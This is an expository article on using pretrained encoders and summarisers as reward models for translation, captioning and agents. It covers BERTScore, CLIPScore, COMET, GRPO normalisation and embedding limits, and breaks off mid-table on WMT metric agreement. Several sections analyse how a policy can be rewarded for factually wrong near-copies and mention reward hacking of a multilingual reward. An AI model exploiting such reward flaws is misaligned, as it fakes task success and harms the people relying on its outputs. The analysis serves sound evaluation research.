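# Pretrained encoders and summarisers as reward models: the biases they bring in and the small errors they miss

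## How encoders and summarisers become scores

In machine learning, a reward is the number that training is meant to increase. The system being trained, called the policy, produces an output or takes a series of actions. A grader scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring results more frequent. For some tasks, the grader can be a simple program that checks whether a sum is right or who won a game of chess. Translations, summaries, image captions and robot behaviour can't be checked this way, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often build the grader from an existing model.

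The pretrained model used in grading may be an encoder, which turns a text or an image into one or more vectors. The grade is then how close the output's vectors are to those of a good answer or of the goal. The model may also be a summariser, a language model that shortens or describes an output or a record of actions before it is scored. Either way, the model was first trained for another purpose, and whatever it learned then carries over into the grades.

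Suppose that a hospital translates its records by machine. A reference is a text that the graders accept as correct and compare outputs with. Here are one reference and three possible outputs:

- **Reference:** The nurse gave the patient 15 milligrams of morphine before the operation.
- **Paraphrase:** Ahead of surgery, the patient received 15 mg of morphine from the nurse.
- **Wrong-dose copy:** The nurse gave the patient 50 milligrams of morphine before the operation.
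- **Negated copy:** The nurse did not give the patient 15 milligrams of morphine before the operation.

The paraphrase is as good as the reference. The other two outputs are false, and either could harm somebody.

Counting shared words mistakenly ranks the wrong-dose copy above the paraphrase. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) describes BLEU as the standard measure of translation quality for over two decades. BLEU calculates the share of an output's word sequences, usually one to four words long, that also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the wrong-dose copy shares 9 of its 11 two-word sequences with the reference, while the paraphrase shares 3 of its 12.

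Researchers developed encoder-based scores largely because word-overlap metrics such as BLEU handle paraphrases badly. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) show that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". They also expected encoders to register some changes of meaning that word counts hardly penalise, such as swapping cause and effect. But an encoder that recognises paraphrases may still miss a small change in wording that alters the meaning.

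### Embeddings and the angle between them

An encoder turns a token (a word or a piece of a word), a whole text or an image into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. In one common version of the image-and-text encoder CLIP, each embedding has 512 numbers. The pretraining task determines where embeddings lie relative to each other, and their meaning comes from these relative positions rather than from any single number.

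BERT, a text encoder, learned by filling in words that its developers had masked out of ordinary text. CLIP learned from 400 million images and captions off the web. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and training pulls the embedding of each image towards that of its own caption and away from the captions of other images. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of reinforcement learning, write the loss for image *i* in a batch of *N* pairs as

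$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(c_{ij}/T)},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, and *T* is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small once the true caption scores well above the rest of the batch. A mirror-image loss does the same for each caption. Neither BERT's task nor CLIP's contains a judgement of correctness, except in so far as a wrong caption is usually the caption of some other picture.

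The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real encoders use only part of that range. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports no negative values between an image and a caption, and mostly values from about 0 to about 0.4. A cosine of 0.35 is therefore high for CLIP but might be very low for a text encoder, so a similarity figure is hard to interpret without knowing the encoder's usual range.

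### BERTScore and CLIPScore

BERTScore compares two texts token by token. The encoder first produces an embedding for every token of the reference and of the output (the "candidate"). These embeddings are contextual: the vector for "patient" depends on the words around it, so that "the patient" and "a patient teacher" yield different vectors for the same word. The procedure then computes the cosine similarity of every reference token with every candidate token, keeps the best match for each, and averages. If the reference has *m* tokens with embeddings $a_1,\dots,a_m$, and the candidate has *n* tokens with embeddings $b_1,\dots,b_n$,

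$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{1\le j\le n}\cos(a_i,b_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{1\le i\le m}\cos(a_i,b_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Recall, *R*, falls when the candidate omits something in the reference, and precision, *P*, falls when it adds something that is not in the reference. People usually report F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

Eleven of the reference's twelve words also appear in the wrong-dose copy, where their similarities are close to 1 but not exactly 1, because the changed number slightly alters the context of every other word. The word "15" is missing, so it is matched to the most similar word available, most likely "50", another number in the same position. That imperfect match counts for a twelfth of the average. In the paraphrase, four of the reference's twelve words are missing and are matched to similar words instead: "operation" probably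 matches "surgery", "gave" matches "received", "milligrams" matches "mg" and "before" matches "ahead". The other eight appear in new contexts, so their matches are probably looser too.

Zhang and colleagues offer an optional correction that gives rare words more weight. Each token's match counts in proportion to its inverse document frequency, $-\log$ of the share of reference sentences in the test set that contain it. A dose would then usually count for more than "the", but no more than any other equally rare word, because the weight doesn't depend on how much an error would matter. Nobody trains the encoder further for BERTScore, but human ratings still play a small part, because the designers used an older set of rated translations to choose which of the encoder's layers supplies the embeddings.

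CLIPScore is simpler, because CLIP produces one vector for a whole image and one for a whole caption. For image embedding *v* and caption embedding *c*,

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c,v),\,0).$$

The factor of 2.5 serves only to stretch the range of scores from 0–0.4 to roughly 0–1. Scoring a caption requires only the picture, not a reference caption. For cases where references exist, Hessel and colleagues also define RefCLIPScore, the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's highest cosine similarity with any reference caption. Putting "A photo depicts" in front of each caption slightly improved agreement with human raters, so it became part of the standard method.

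### Learned metrics, and texts encoded apart or together

A learned metric starts from a pretrained encoder and trains it further on human ratings, so that the output is a predicted quality score instead of a raw similarity. COMET, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, developed for machine translation, takes three texts: the source *s*, the machine's translation *h* and a reference *r*. A multilingual encoder processes each one separately. COMET mixes the encoder's layers with learned weights, averages the token embeddings into one vector per text, and joins the results into a single long vector,

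$$[\,h;\; r;\; h\odot s;\; h\odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,],$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The products and absolute differences make disagreements between the texts easier to pick up. A small network maps the vector to a score, and training minimises the squared distance between that score and the human one.

A second version of COMET learns from rankings. It is trained to place the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference than the worse one, by at least a fixed margin, and it computes a translation's score from its distances to both.

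The errors a learned metric can detect depend partly on the ratings used to train it. One of the COMET models was trained on about 12,000 translations of customer-support chats in which trained annotators had marked errors. A minor error counted 1, a major one 5 and a critical one 10, relative to sentence length. An annotator would presumably mark a wrong dose of morphine as critical, so the target score would fall steeply. Whether the predicted score also falls depends on how many such errors the training data contained and on whether the embeddings of "15" and "50" differ enough for the small network to use.

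In *BLEURT* (2020), BERT processes the reference and the candidate together as one sequence, and a linear layer turns the vector $v$ of a special summary token into a predicted human rating, $\hat{y} = Wv + b$. Models that process two texts jointly are called cross-encoders, while those that embed each text separately, as COMET's encoder does, are called bi-encoders.

Cross-encoders are much slower than bi-encoders at comparing many texts. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took 65 hours with BERT as a cross-encoder, which has to run once for each of some 50 million pairs. Encoding each sentence separately took about 5 seconds in total, and comparing the embeddings took about 0.01 seconds. But a cross-encoder has the advantage of processing both texts together. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021)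 joins them with a separator token, so "50" in one can directly affect how the network processes "15" in the other. A bi-encoder has to encode the wrong-dose copy without access to the reference, so the comparison can't use any detail missing from the resulting vector.

### Three places for a summariser

Summarisers are used in scoring in three different ways. The simplest is compression. When a hospital record, research report or agent log is too long for the scorer, a language model condenses it to a paragraph and the scorer grades that paragraph. If the summary reads "the nurse gave morphine before the operation", it omits the dose, so the reference and the wrong-dose copy become identical and no scorer that sees only the summary can tell them apart.

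In other designs, a summariser describes the agent's behaviour in words. Given a video or a list of actions from a household robot, for example, it might write "the robot moved the cup to the sink". An encoder then measures how close that sentence is to the goal, "put the cup in the sink". This differs from asking a language model whether the agent succeeded, because the summariser gives no verdict and the encoder receives only the description.

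Finally, the score can be the model's own probability for a text. *BARTScore* (2021) uses BART, a pretrained text-to-text model of the kind that writes summaries, and defines the score of a text *y* given a text *x* as

$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m}\omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta),$$

with equal weights $\omega_t$, so that in effect it is the average log probability per token. The direction matters. The probability of the output given the source document is meant to capture faithfulness, that of the output given the reference precision, and that of the reference given the output recall. No embedding similarity appears anywhere. A logarithm also has no lower limit, so one token that the model finds very improbable can pull the average down further than one poor match can in BERTScore. If BART gives "50" a probability of one in a thousand after a source that contains "15",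 that token contributes −6.9 to the sum. An unusual but correct word can be just as improbable.

*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a training reward. Given a film clip, the policy writes notes containing its observations and reasoning, then generates a character's next line. One part of the reward is the increase in a frozen model's average log probability for the true next line when the policy's notes are added to the original input. The designers evidently foresaw that the policy could copy the answer into its reasoning, so they remove sentences that do this and subtract a penalty for any copying that remains.

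### From a score to a choice to a training signal

The mildest use of a score is to report quality. A researcher averages each system's scores over a test set and compares the averages, which does not directly change any system.

A score can also choose among outputs. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a model samples many outputs for one input and keeps the one that scores best on average against the others:

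$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} S(y, y').$$

Here *C* is the set of samples and *S* is the metric, such as COMET. The other samples stand in for the missing reference, so the method favours whatever the samples agree on, as measured by *S*. If only one sample gives a wrong dose, it is rejected only if the error lowers its score and better wording doesn't make up the difference.

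As a reward, the score shapes the model itself. Much current work of this kind uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with their model DeepSeekMath. For each prompt the policy produces a group of *G* outputs, each output *i* receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

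*OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a standard deviation at or near zero. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the less the rewards for a prompt vary, the more dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the differences between them. Suppose the policy translates the morphine sentence four times. In this invented example, three correct paraphrases score 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92, while the wrong-dose copy scores 0.96 because its wording is familiar. The mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is about 0.024, so the wrong-dose copy gets an advantage of +1.63 and two of the correct translations get −0.82. A gap of a few hundredths, which would look negligible in a results table,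 therefore pushes the policy strongly towards the error.

GRPO can also amplify a small difference in score. If a group holds only two outputs, a perfect copy at 0.970 and the wrong-dose copy at 0.965, their advantages are +1 and −1, and training pushes strongly towards the right dose. A small drop in score can therefore be enough to correct the error, but problems arise when differences in wording change the score more than the error does.

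Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, train a model on Tibetan in this way, with eight outputs per prompt. The main reward depends on the cosine similarity *s* between sentence embeddings of the output and the reference. It is zero when *s* is at or below a threshold τ, and $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ when *s* is higher. Because their encoder covers several languages, an output that mixed Tibetan with another language could still score well, so they added a rule that checks the script and gives a separate reward for staying in one language. They describe the rule as a guard against reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting its flaws without doing the task better. Wang and colleagues likewise use BERTScore's F1 for the spoken line and CLIP similarity for the description of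 the scene, and they standardise each reward within the group before adding them up.

For agents, the reward can be as simple as $r(s,g) = \mathbf{w}(s)^{\top}\mathbf{u}(g)$, the cosine similarity between embeddings of the agent's current observation and a goal stated in words. Klissarov and colleagues describe several such systems. MineCLIP, a version of CLIP that Fan and colleagues trained on footage of the video game Minecraft, compares the last 16 frames with an instruction such as "Combat zombie". Du and colleagues use the similarity as a reward only when it exceeds a threshold, because imperfect embeddings would otherwise produce frequent small, meaningless rewards.

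These scores are fast to compute. Hessel and colleagues graded roughly 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. The scores also grade every output. An exact-match check gives zero to nearly everything an untrained policy produces, so the policy gets no direction for improvement, whereas a similarity score separates poor attempts from hopeless ones. Klissarov and colleagues credit this steady reward with much better exploration in games like Minecraft. Similarity scores also accept paraphrases, which is why Zhang, Liu and colleagues used them. They wanted their model to learn meanings rather than memorise the phrasing of a small corpus.

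### Bias and insensitivity

Two faults can spoil such a score, and they are easy to confuse. *S* denotes the score and *Q* denotes the true quality of an output, as a careful judge of the task would rate it.

Bias is a systematic difference in score between outputs of equal quality, unlike noise, which is random and averages out. For two classes of output, *A* and *B*, the bias is the average score *S* of outputs in *A* with quality *q*, minus the average for outputs in *B* with the same *q*. The classes might be long and short answers, two dialects, or close copies and free paraphrases.

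A score is insensitive if it does not fall when an output becomes wrong. Let *y* be a correct output and *y′* the same output with one change that makes it false. The score is insensitive to that kind of change if $S(y) - S(y')$ is typically near zero or negative. A score may react to negation but not to numbers, so a claim of insensitivity should always specify the kind of error.

Invented scores for the hospital sentences show that the faults are independent:

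| Score has | Exact copy of reference | Paraphrase | Wrong-dose copy | Negated copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Insensitivity only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A policy trained on the biased score will drift towards the reference's phrasing, which may be dull, but it will get the dose right. The insensitive score rewards neither a particular phrasing nor the correct dose, so whether the policy keeps the accuracy it had before training depends on other influences. When a score has both faults, the wrong-dose copy gets 0.99 and the correct paraphrase gets 0.90. The 0.99 is a false positive reward, which is a reward for an output that does not meet the goal. A policy that now writes paraphrases would gain 0.09 by copying the reference's wording with the wrong dose, and only another 0.01 by then correcting the dose.

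## What the mathematics predicts

The scores in that table are made up, but BERTScore's formula can easily produce a pattern like the one in the last row. The formula averages over tokens, so an error in one token has little effect on the overall score.

### How an average hides one error

The similarities in this example are illustrative. A reference has 20 tokens, and an output copies it closely but gets one number wrong. Nineteen tokens match at 0.98, while the wrong number matches the right one at 0.80. The recall is

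$$\frac{19 \times 0.98 + 0.80}{20} = 0.971.$$

If the matches are the same in the other direction, precision and F1 are also 0.971. A correct paraphrase whose tokens all match at 0.90 scores 0.90, so the false sentence scores 0.071 higher.

A near copy with the right number would have scored 0.98, so the error lowers the score by 0.009. In general, one bad match lowers the score by $(s - s_w)/m$, where *m* is the number of tokens, *s* is the usual similarity and $s_w$ is the similarity of the bad match. In a text of 200 tokens, the same error lowers the score by only 0.0009, while paraphrasing still lowers it by 0.08 because it weakens the matches throughout the text. The problem therefore gets worse as texts get longer.

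The near copy would still score 0.908 and beat the paraphrase with eight wrong tokens out of 20. A single wrong token would need a similarity of −0.62 to bring its score down to 0.90. Giving rare words more weight, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, helps only if the wrong token weighs about 15 times as much as the average of the others. Under their formula, a token that occurs in one reference sentence in a thousand weighs only ten times as much as a token that occurs in half of them.

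This argument is weakest where it assumes that the other 19 matches stay at 0.98, since a wrong word also changes the context of its neighbours. The near copy would score below the paraphrase only if its tokens lost more than 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 in similarity in total. The wrong number accounts for 0.18 of this, so the other tokens would have to lose about 0.075 each on average. The formula doesn't rule out a loss that large. It seems unlikely for a changed dose but less so for "not", which reverses the meaning of the whole sentence.

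### Crowded embeddings and rescaled scores

Scores like 0.97 and 0.90 look close together partly because encoders use their embedding space unevenly. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes the embeddings of contextual encoders as concentrated in a narrow cone. This concentration, called anisotropy, means that even unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity.

A simple model shows the effect on errors. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that a share *q* of its squared length lies along one direction common to all embeddings. The similarity of two tokens is then

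$$\cos = q + (1-q)\rho,$$

where ρ is the cosine between the parts that differ. If *q* is 0.6, unrelated tokens (ρ = 0) have a similarity of 0.60, and even tokens whose individual parts point in opposite directions (ρ = −1) have a similarity of 0.20. The −0.62 that the near copy would need is therefore impossible. With the wrong token at the minimum of 0.20, the near copy scores 0.941 and still wins.

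A common remedy for crowded scores is to rescale them against a baseline *b*, the average score of unrelated texts:

$$s' = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

Let *b* be 0.70, which is higher than 0.60 because BERTScore keeps the best match for each token. Rescaling then moves the correct near copy from 0.98 to 0.933, the wrong one from 0.971 to 0.903, and the paraphrase from 0.90 to 0.667. This makes the scores easier to read but keeps their order, since rescaling only subtracts a constant and divides by a positive one. The error still lowers the score by only about a ninth as much as the paraphrase's wording does.

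### From a small gap to a large advantage

Now suppose that a policy trained with GRPO writes four translations of one sentence. Three are wrong near copies with a reward of 0.97, and one is a correct paraphrase with a reward of 0.90. The mean is 0.9525 and the standard deviation is 0.0303, so the advantages are

$$\frac{0.97-0.9525}{0.0303} \approx +0.58 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.90-0.9525}{0.0303} \approx -1.73.$$

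Training makes the three false translations more likely and the correct one less likely. These figures use the population standard deviation, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does in its analysis of GRPO. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of outputs and would give +0.50 and −1.50.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap from the result, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap. If one output in a group of *G* scores below the others and the others tie, its advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$ and theirs is $1/\sqrt{G-1}$, whether the gap is 0.07 or 0.0007. (The small constant in the denominator matters only for even smaller gaps.) Baseline rescaling cancels out for the same reason. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two outputs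 per group, only the sign of the difference affects the advantages.

This division is useful when small differences in reward reflect real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random noise, and concludes that the division does harm when the rewards are noisy and close together. In its experiments with a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, omitting the division improved the quality and variety of the outputs. With sparse, noise-free rewards, omitting it made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the random error in each prompt's training update. This bound is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards.

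In long texts, noise could hide the error altogether. Suppose harmless differences in wording give the scores for a 200-token text a standard deviation of 0.01. The wrong dose lowers the score by 0.0009, which reduces the output's advantage by only about 0.09, while an ordinary variation in wording shifts it by 1.

Some developers leave the division out. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this variant, Dr. GRPO, as a fix for the way GRPO gives the most weight to prompts on which nearly all outputs get the same result. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight GRPO gives to a small improvement in the success rate *p* as $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%, whereas Dr. GRPO weights every improvement equally.

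For the four translations, Dr. GRPO would give advantages of +0.0175 and −0.0525. The prompt would have much less influence on training, but its update would still be in the wrong direction. Collecting more samples wouldn't fix this, because the preference for near copies is a bias rather than noise.

However, the push can change direction during training. Suppose the group contains a correct near copy at 0.98, two wrong ones at 0.971 and the paraphrase at 0.90. The correct copy gets an advantage of +0.76, the wrong copies get +0.48 and the paraphrase gets −1.72. Once the policy has stopped paraphrasing, a group might consist of one correct copy and three wrong ones. The correct copy then gets +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58, so training favours the right dose. In short sentences with little noise, then, the policy might learn the reference's wording first and its facts only later, provided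 it still sometimes writes the correct number.

### What contrastive training can leave out

All of this depends on how similarly an encoder represents a right and a wrong text, which depends on its training. Contrastive training, used for CLIP and many sentence encoders, only requires the encoder to tell a matched pair from the mismatched pairs in the same batch.

A photograph might have the caption "A nurse hands a patient a cup", while the other captions in the batch describe a dog on a beach, a city at night and a plate of pasta. An encoder that registers only "nurse", "patient" and "cup" can pick out the right caption. It would give the same score to "A patient hands a nurse a cup" and nearly the same to "A nurse does not hand a patient a cup", but the batch will seldom include either sentence as an alternative.

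An example with invented numbers shows how little learning word order can reduce CLIP's loss. Suppose the true caption has a similarity of 0.30, each of 30,000 others has 0.10, and *T* is 0.01. Each wrong caption then adds $e^{-20}$ to the ratio inside the logarithm, and the total loss is about 0.00006. If the batch also contained the caption with nurse and patient swapped, and the encoder also scored it at 0.30, the loss would rise to about 0.69. But if that happened in only one batch in 10,000, learning the difference would reduce the average loss by about 0.00007.

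A low contrastive loss therefore doesn't show whether an encoder registers word order or negation. A large dataset contains many similar captions, and larger batches bring more of them together. Developers can also add "hard negatives", mismatches chosen for their similarity to the right answer. If every batch contained the swapped caption, an encoder that ignored word order could not get its loss below 0.69.

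BERT is trained to fill in masked words, which often requires using word order, and "not" can change which words are plausible. But many numbers fit equally well into "The nurse gave the patient ___ milligrams", so this training encourages similar embeddings for different doses.

### Whether the angles mean anything

An encoder may capture a detail without that detail affecting the angle between embeddings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the angles are partly arbitrary in some models. They study matrix factorisation, a linear method that recommender systems use to predict which items a user will choose. The method gives each user and each item a vector, and the prediction is the dot product of the two.

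Suppose two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles and so have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every item and dividing the first coordinate of every user by three leaves every prediction unchanged, but it moves the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Doing the same to the second coordinate instead gives a cosine of −0.8. If training only rewards correct predictions, it doesn't favour any of these three cosines over the others.

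Whether the ambiguity arises depends on a detail of the training objective. Let *X* be the table of which users chose which items, *XA* the user embeddings and *B* the item embeddings. One common objective is

$$\min_{A,B}\; \lVert X - XAB^{\top}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert^2.$$

The second term discourages large values, but it depends only on the product $AB^{\top}$. For any invertible diagonal matrix *D*, replacing *A* with *AD* and *B* with $BD^{-1}$ leaves the product unchanged. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of *D* makes the cosine between any two different items zero. A second objective replaces the last term with $\lambda(\lVert XA\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2)$, which penalises the two sets of embeddings separately. Its solution is unique except for rotations, and rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change the angles between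 them.

Steck and his co-authors prove this for linear models and illustrate it with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems but don't demonstrate any. They also leave open whether the unique cosines from the second objective are good measures of similarity.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training with one measure and then scoring with another. He argues that requiring every item embedding to have length 1 during training rules out rescaling, because rescaling would change some of the lengths. His proof overlooks some exceptions. If the two items above are scaled to length 1, multiplying the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5. Such exceptions require a special arrangement of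 the items, so his conclusion should still hold for most large collections.

Bouhsine lists CLIP and the sentence-transformers family among the encoders that normalise their embeddings during training, so the criticism largely doesn't apply to CLIPScore. It applies more to BERTScore, because BERT's training task doesn't use cosines and the embeddings are normalised only afterwards, which Bouhsine concedes is a problem. Still, choosing the BERT layer whose scores best agree with human ratings should screen out layers whose angles are meaningless.

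Users of commercial encoders may not know which case applies to them. According to *Semantics at an Angle* (2025), OpenAI's and Google's embedding models returned vectors of length 1 as of April 2025, while many others did not. Users can't tell from a length of 1 whether the developers normalised the vectors during training. A well-defined cosine also isn't necessarily useful, since "15" and "50" could have a similarity of 0.95 even in an encoder with no ambiguity.

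### How much one vector can hold

CLIPScore and sentence-embedding rewards compress a whole text into one vector, which raises the question of whether there is enough room for every detail. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit for search engines. They assume *n* documents, with *k* of them relevant to each query, and vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions. Each relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. If every possible set of *k* documents is to be the answer to some query, then

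$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}.$$

The proof is geometric. Two queries with different answers must lie at least 2γ apart, and a sphere can hold only a limited number of points that far apart. With a million documents and a required gap of 0.2, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions when *k* is 2, 425 when *k* is 100 and 3,296 when *k* is 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096 dimensions.

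For a reward, the query is the reference or goal, the documents are the possible outputs, and the relevant documents are the correct outputs. The theorem then implies that no single-vector score can separate right from wrong under every conceivable definition of "right". But a translation reward needs only one definition per sentence, and two dimensions are enough to place one correct translation closer to the reference than one copy with the wrong dose. With CLIP's 512 dimensions and the same gap, the formula would allow up to about $10^{533}$ different sets of correct outputs, so the theorem can hardly explain why a reward misses a wrong dose.

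Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, are more optimistic about capacity. They prove that $2k+1$ dimensions are always enough if the gap can be arbitrarily small. The gap this construction guarantees is too small to be useful in practice, around $10^{-25}$ for pairs among a million documents. But they also prove that a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log n$ gives nearly the largest gap possible, so the requirement grows slowly with the size of the collection. Like the theorem of Weller and colleagues, this result concerns the best possible vectors, whereas an encoder has to compute its vectors from words.

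Experiments suggest that computing the vectors is the harder part. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short profiles such as "Jon likes apples" and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. Leading single-vector encoders struggled to place even 20% of the right answers in their top 100. They also failed on a version with only 46 profiles, for which freely chosen vectors need just 12 dimensions. The encoders' vectors have at least 1,024, so too few dimensions can't explain that failure.

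Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept an encoder's document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best possible query vector. On nearly all of 20 datasets, that vector retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, while trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%. After contrastive training on some of LIMIT's queries, one large encoder was perfect on those queries but retrieved only 6.8% of the right documents for new ones. The researchers acknowledge that a different training procedure might do better.

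They also prove that such learning can be hard in principle. In their artificial task, the right answer depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so changing one word can change the answer. A small network could represent the solution, but a learner that receives only averages over the training examples would need exponentially many of them. A learner with access to individual examples can solve the task quickly with linear algebra, so the difficulty is specific to learning from averages.

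Weller and colleagues' theorem does not cover BERTScore, because BERTScore keeps one vector per token. That can be a large advantage. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) construct search tasks that would require exponentially long single vectors but can be handled with sets of vectors of moderate size. On LIMIT, a model with one vector per token retrieved 99.8% of the right documents for new queries after training by Wikum and colleagues. BERTScore therefore has more capacity to represent the wrong dose, but its averaging then removes most of the effect on the score.

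### What would have to be measured

These arguments show what a score can hide, but none of them gives the similarity between "15" and "50" in any actual encoder. For that, somebody has to edit correct texts and record the scores. Let *y* be a near copy of the reference, *y′* the same text with an error and *p* a correct paraphrase. The wrong text wins when

$$S(y) - S(y') < S(y) - S(p),$$

so a measured drop for the error means little until one also knows the drop for the paraphrase. The comparison has to be made separately for doses, names, negation and word order, and at different lengths.

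Inserting any word into a sentence shifts the words after it and may change their embeddings, so a harmless edit of the same size is a useful control. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) inserts "not" at a random place in a sentence and, separately, an article such as "the". The researchers measure how similar each edited sentence is to the original, then calculate how much the two distributions of similarities overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For a Dutch encoder and short Dutch descriptions of skills, the overlap was only 0.02, so some encoders clearly react to negation. However, random insertion often produces bad grammar, and an encoder may react to that as well. For English, the researchers therefore added a check with more grammatical negations.

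A small overlap doesn't make the encoder safe to use as a reward. Suppose that sentences with an extra article score 0.98, negated ones 0.95 and correct paraphrases 0.90, with almost no variation. The overlap is zero, but the negated sentences always score higher than the correct paraphrases.

For GRPO, the texts should also come from the policy itself, in the groups that training will compare. If a policy never writes near copies that contain an error alongside correct paraphrases, their ranking has no effect on it. If it does, the effect depends on how much the error lowers the score relative to the usual spread of scores within a group. A drop of 0.009 is large when that spread is 0.002, but hard to detect when it is 0.05.

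## What agreement with human ratings shows and hides

Researchers usually validate a metric by using it to score outputs that people have already rated, then calculating how well the two sets of numbers agree. This takes less work than editing texts and recording each drop in score. Such agreement is the main evidence for encoder-based scores.

### How researchers measure agreement

The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when metric scores rise in a straight line with human ratings and 0 when there is no linear relation. At the system level, researchers average the ratings and the metric scores of each translation system and correlate the averages. At the segment level, they correlate the ratings and metric scores of individual sentences or paragraphs. System-level correlations are usually much higher, because averaging over hundreds of outputs cancels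 most of a metric's random errors.

Another measure, pairwise accuracy, is the share of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order. A pair can be two systems or two translations of the same source. Random guessing gets 50% right on average if the raters never tie.

Zhang and colleagues validated BERTScore in 2019 on the outputs of 363 systems, 351 for translation and 12 for image captions. Their main test used 149 translation systems from 2018 in 14 translation directions. In 12 directions, BERTScore's F1 had a system-level correlation with human ratings of at least 0.967, but BLEU's was at least 0.947 in the same 12, so there was little room for improvement. F1 had a higher correlation than BLEU in every direction except Turkish to English, where F1's was 0.50 and BLEU's was 0.66. That test had only five systems, so one unusual system could have changed the result completely.

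### The WMT contests of 2025 and 2026

Each year WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a contest for metrics with new translations and new human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compares encoder-based metrics with word-overlap metrics and with language-model judges, which are general chatbots prompted to grade a translation. The contest included about 20 translation systems per language pair. For most pairs, raters marked the errors in each translation, then scored it from 0 to 100.

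*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on a translation model, reproduces the organisers' results for the 2026 contest. The table shows a few metrics from both years. COMET-22 is a 2022 version of COMET, and chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference.

| Score | Systems, 2025 | Single translations, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Single translations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
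| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |

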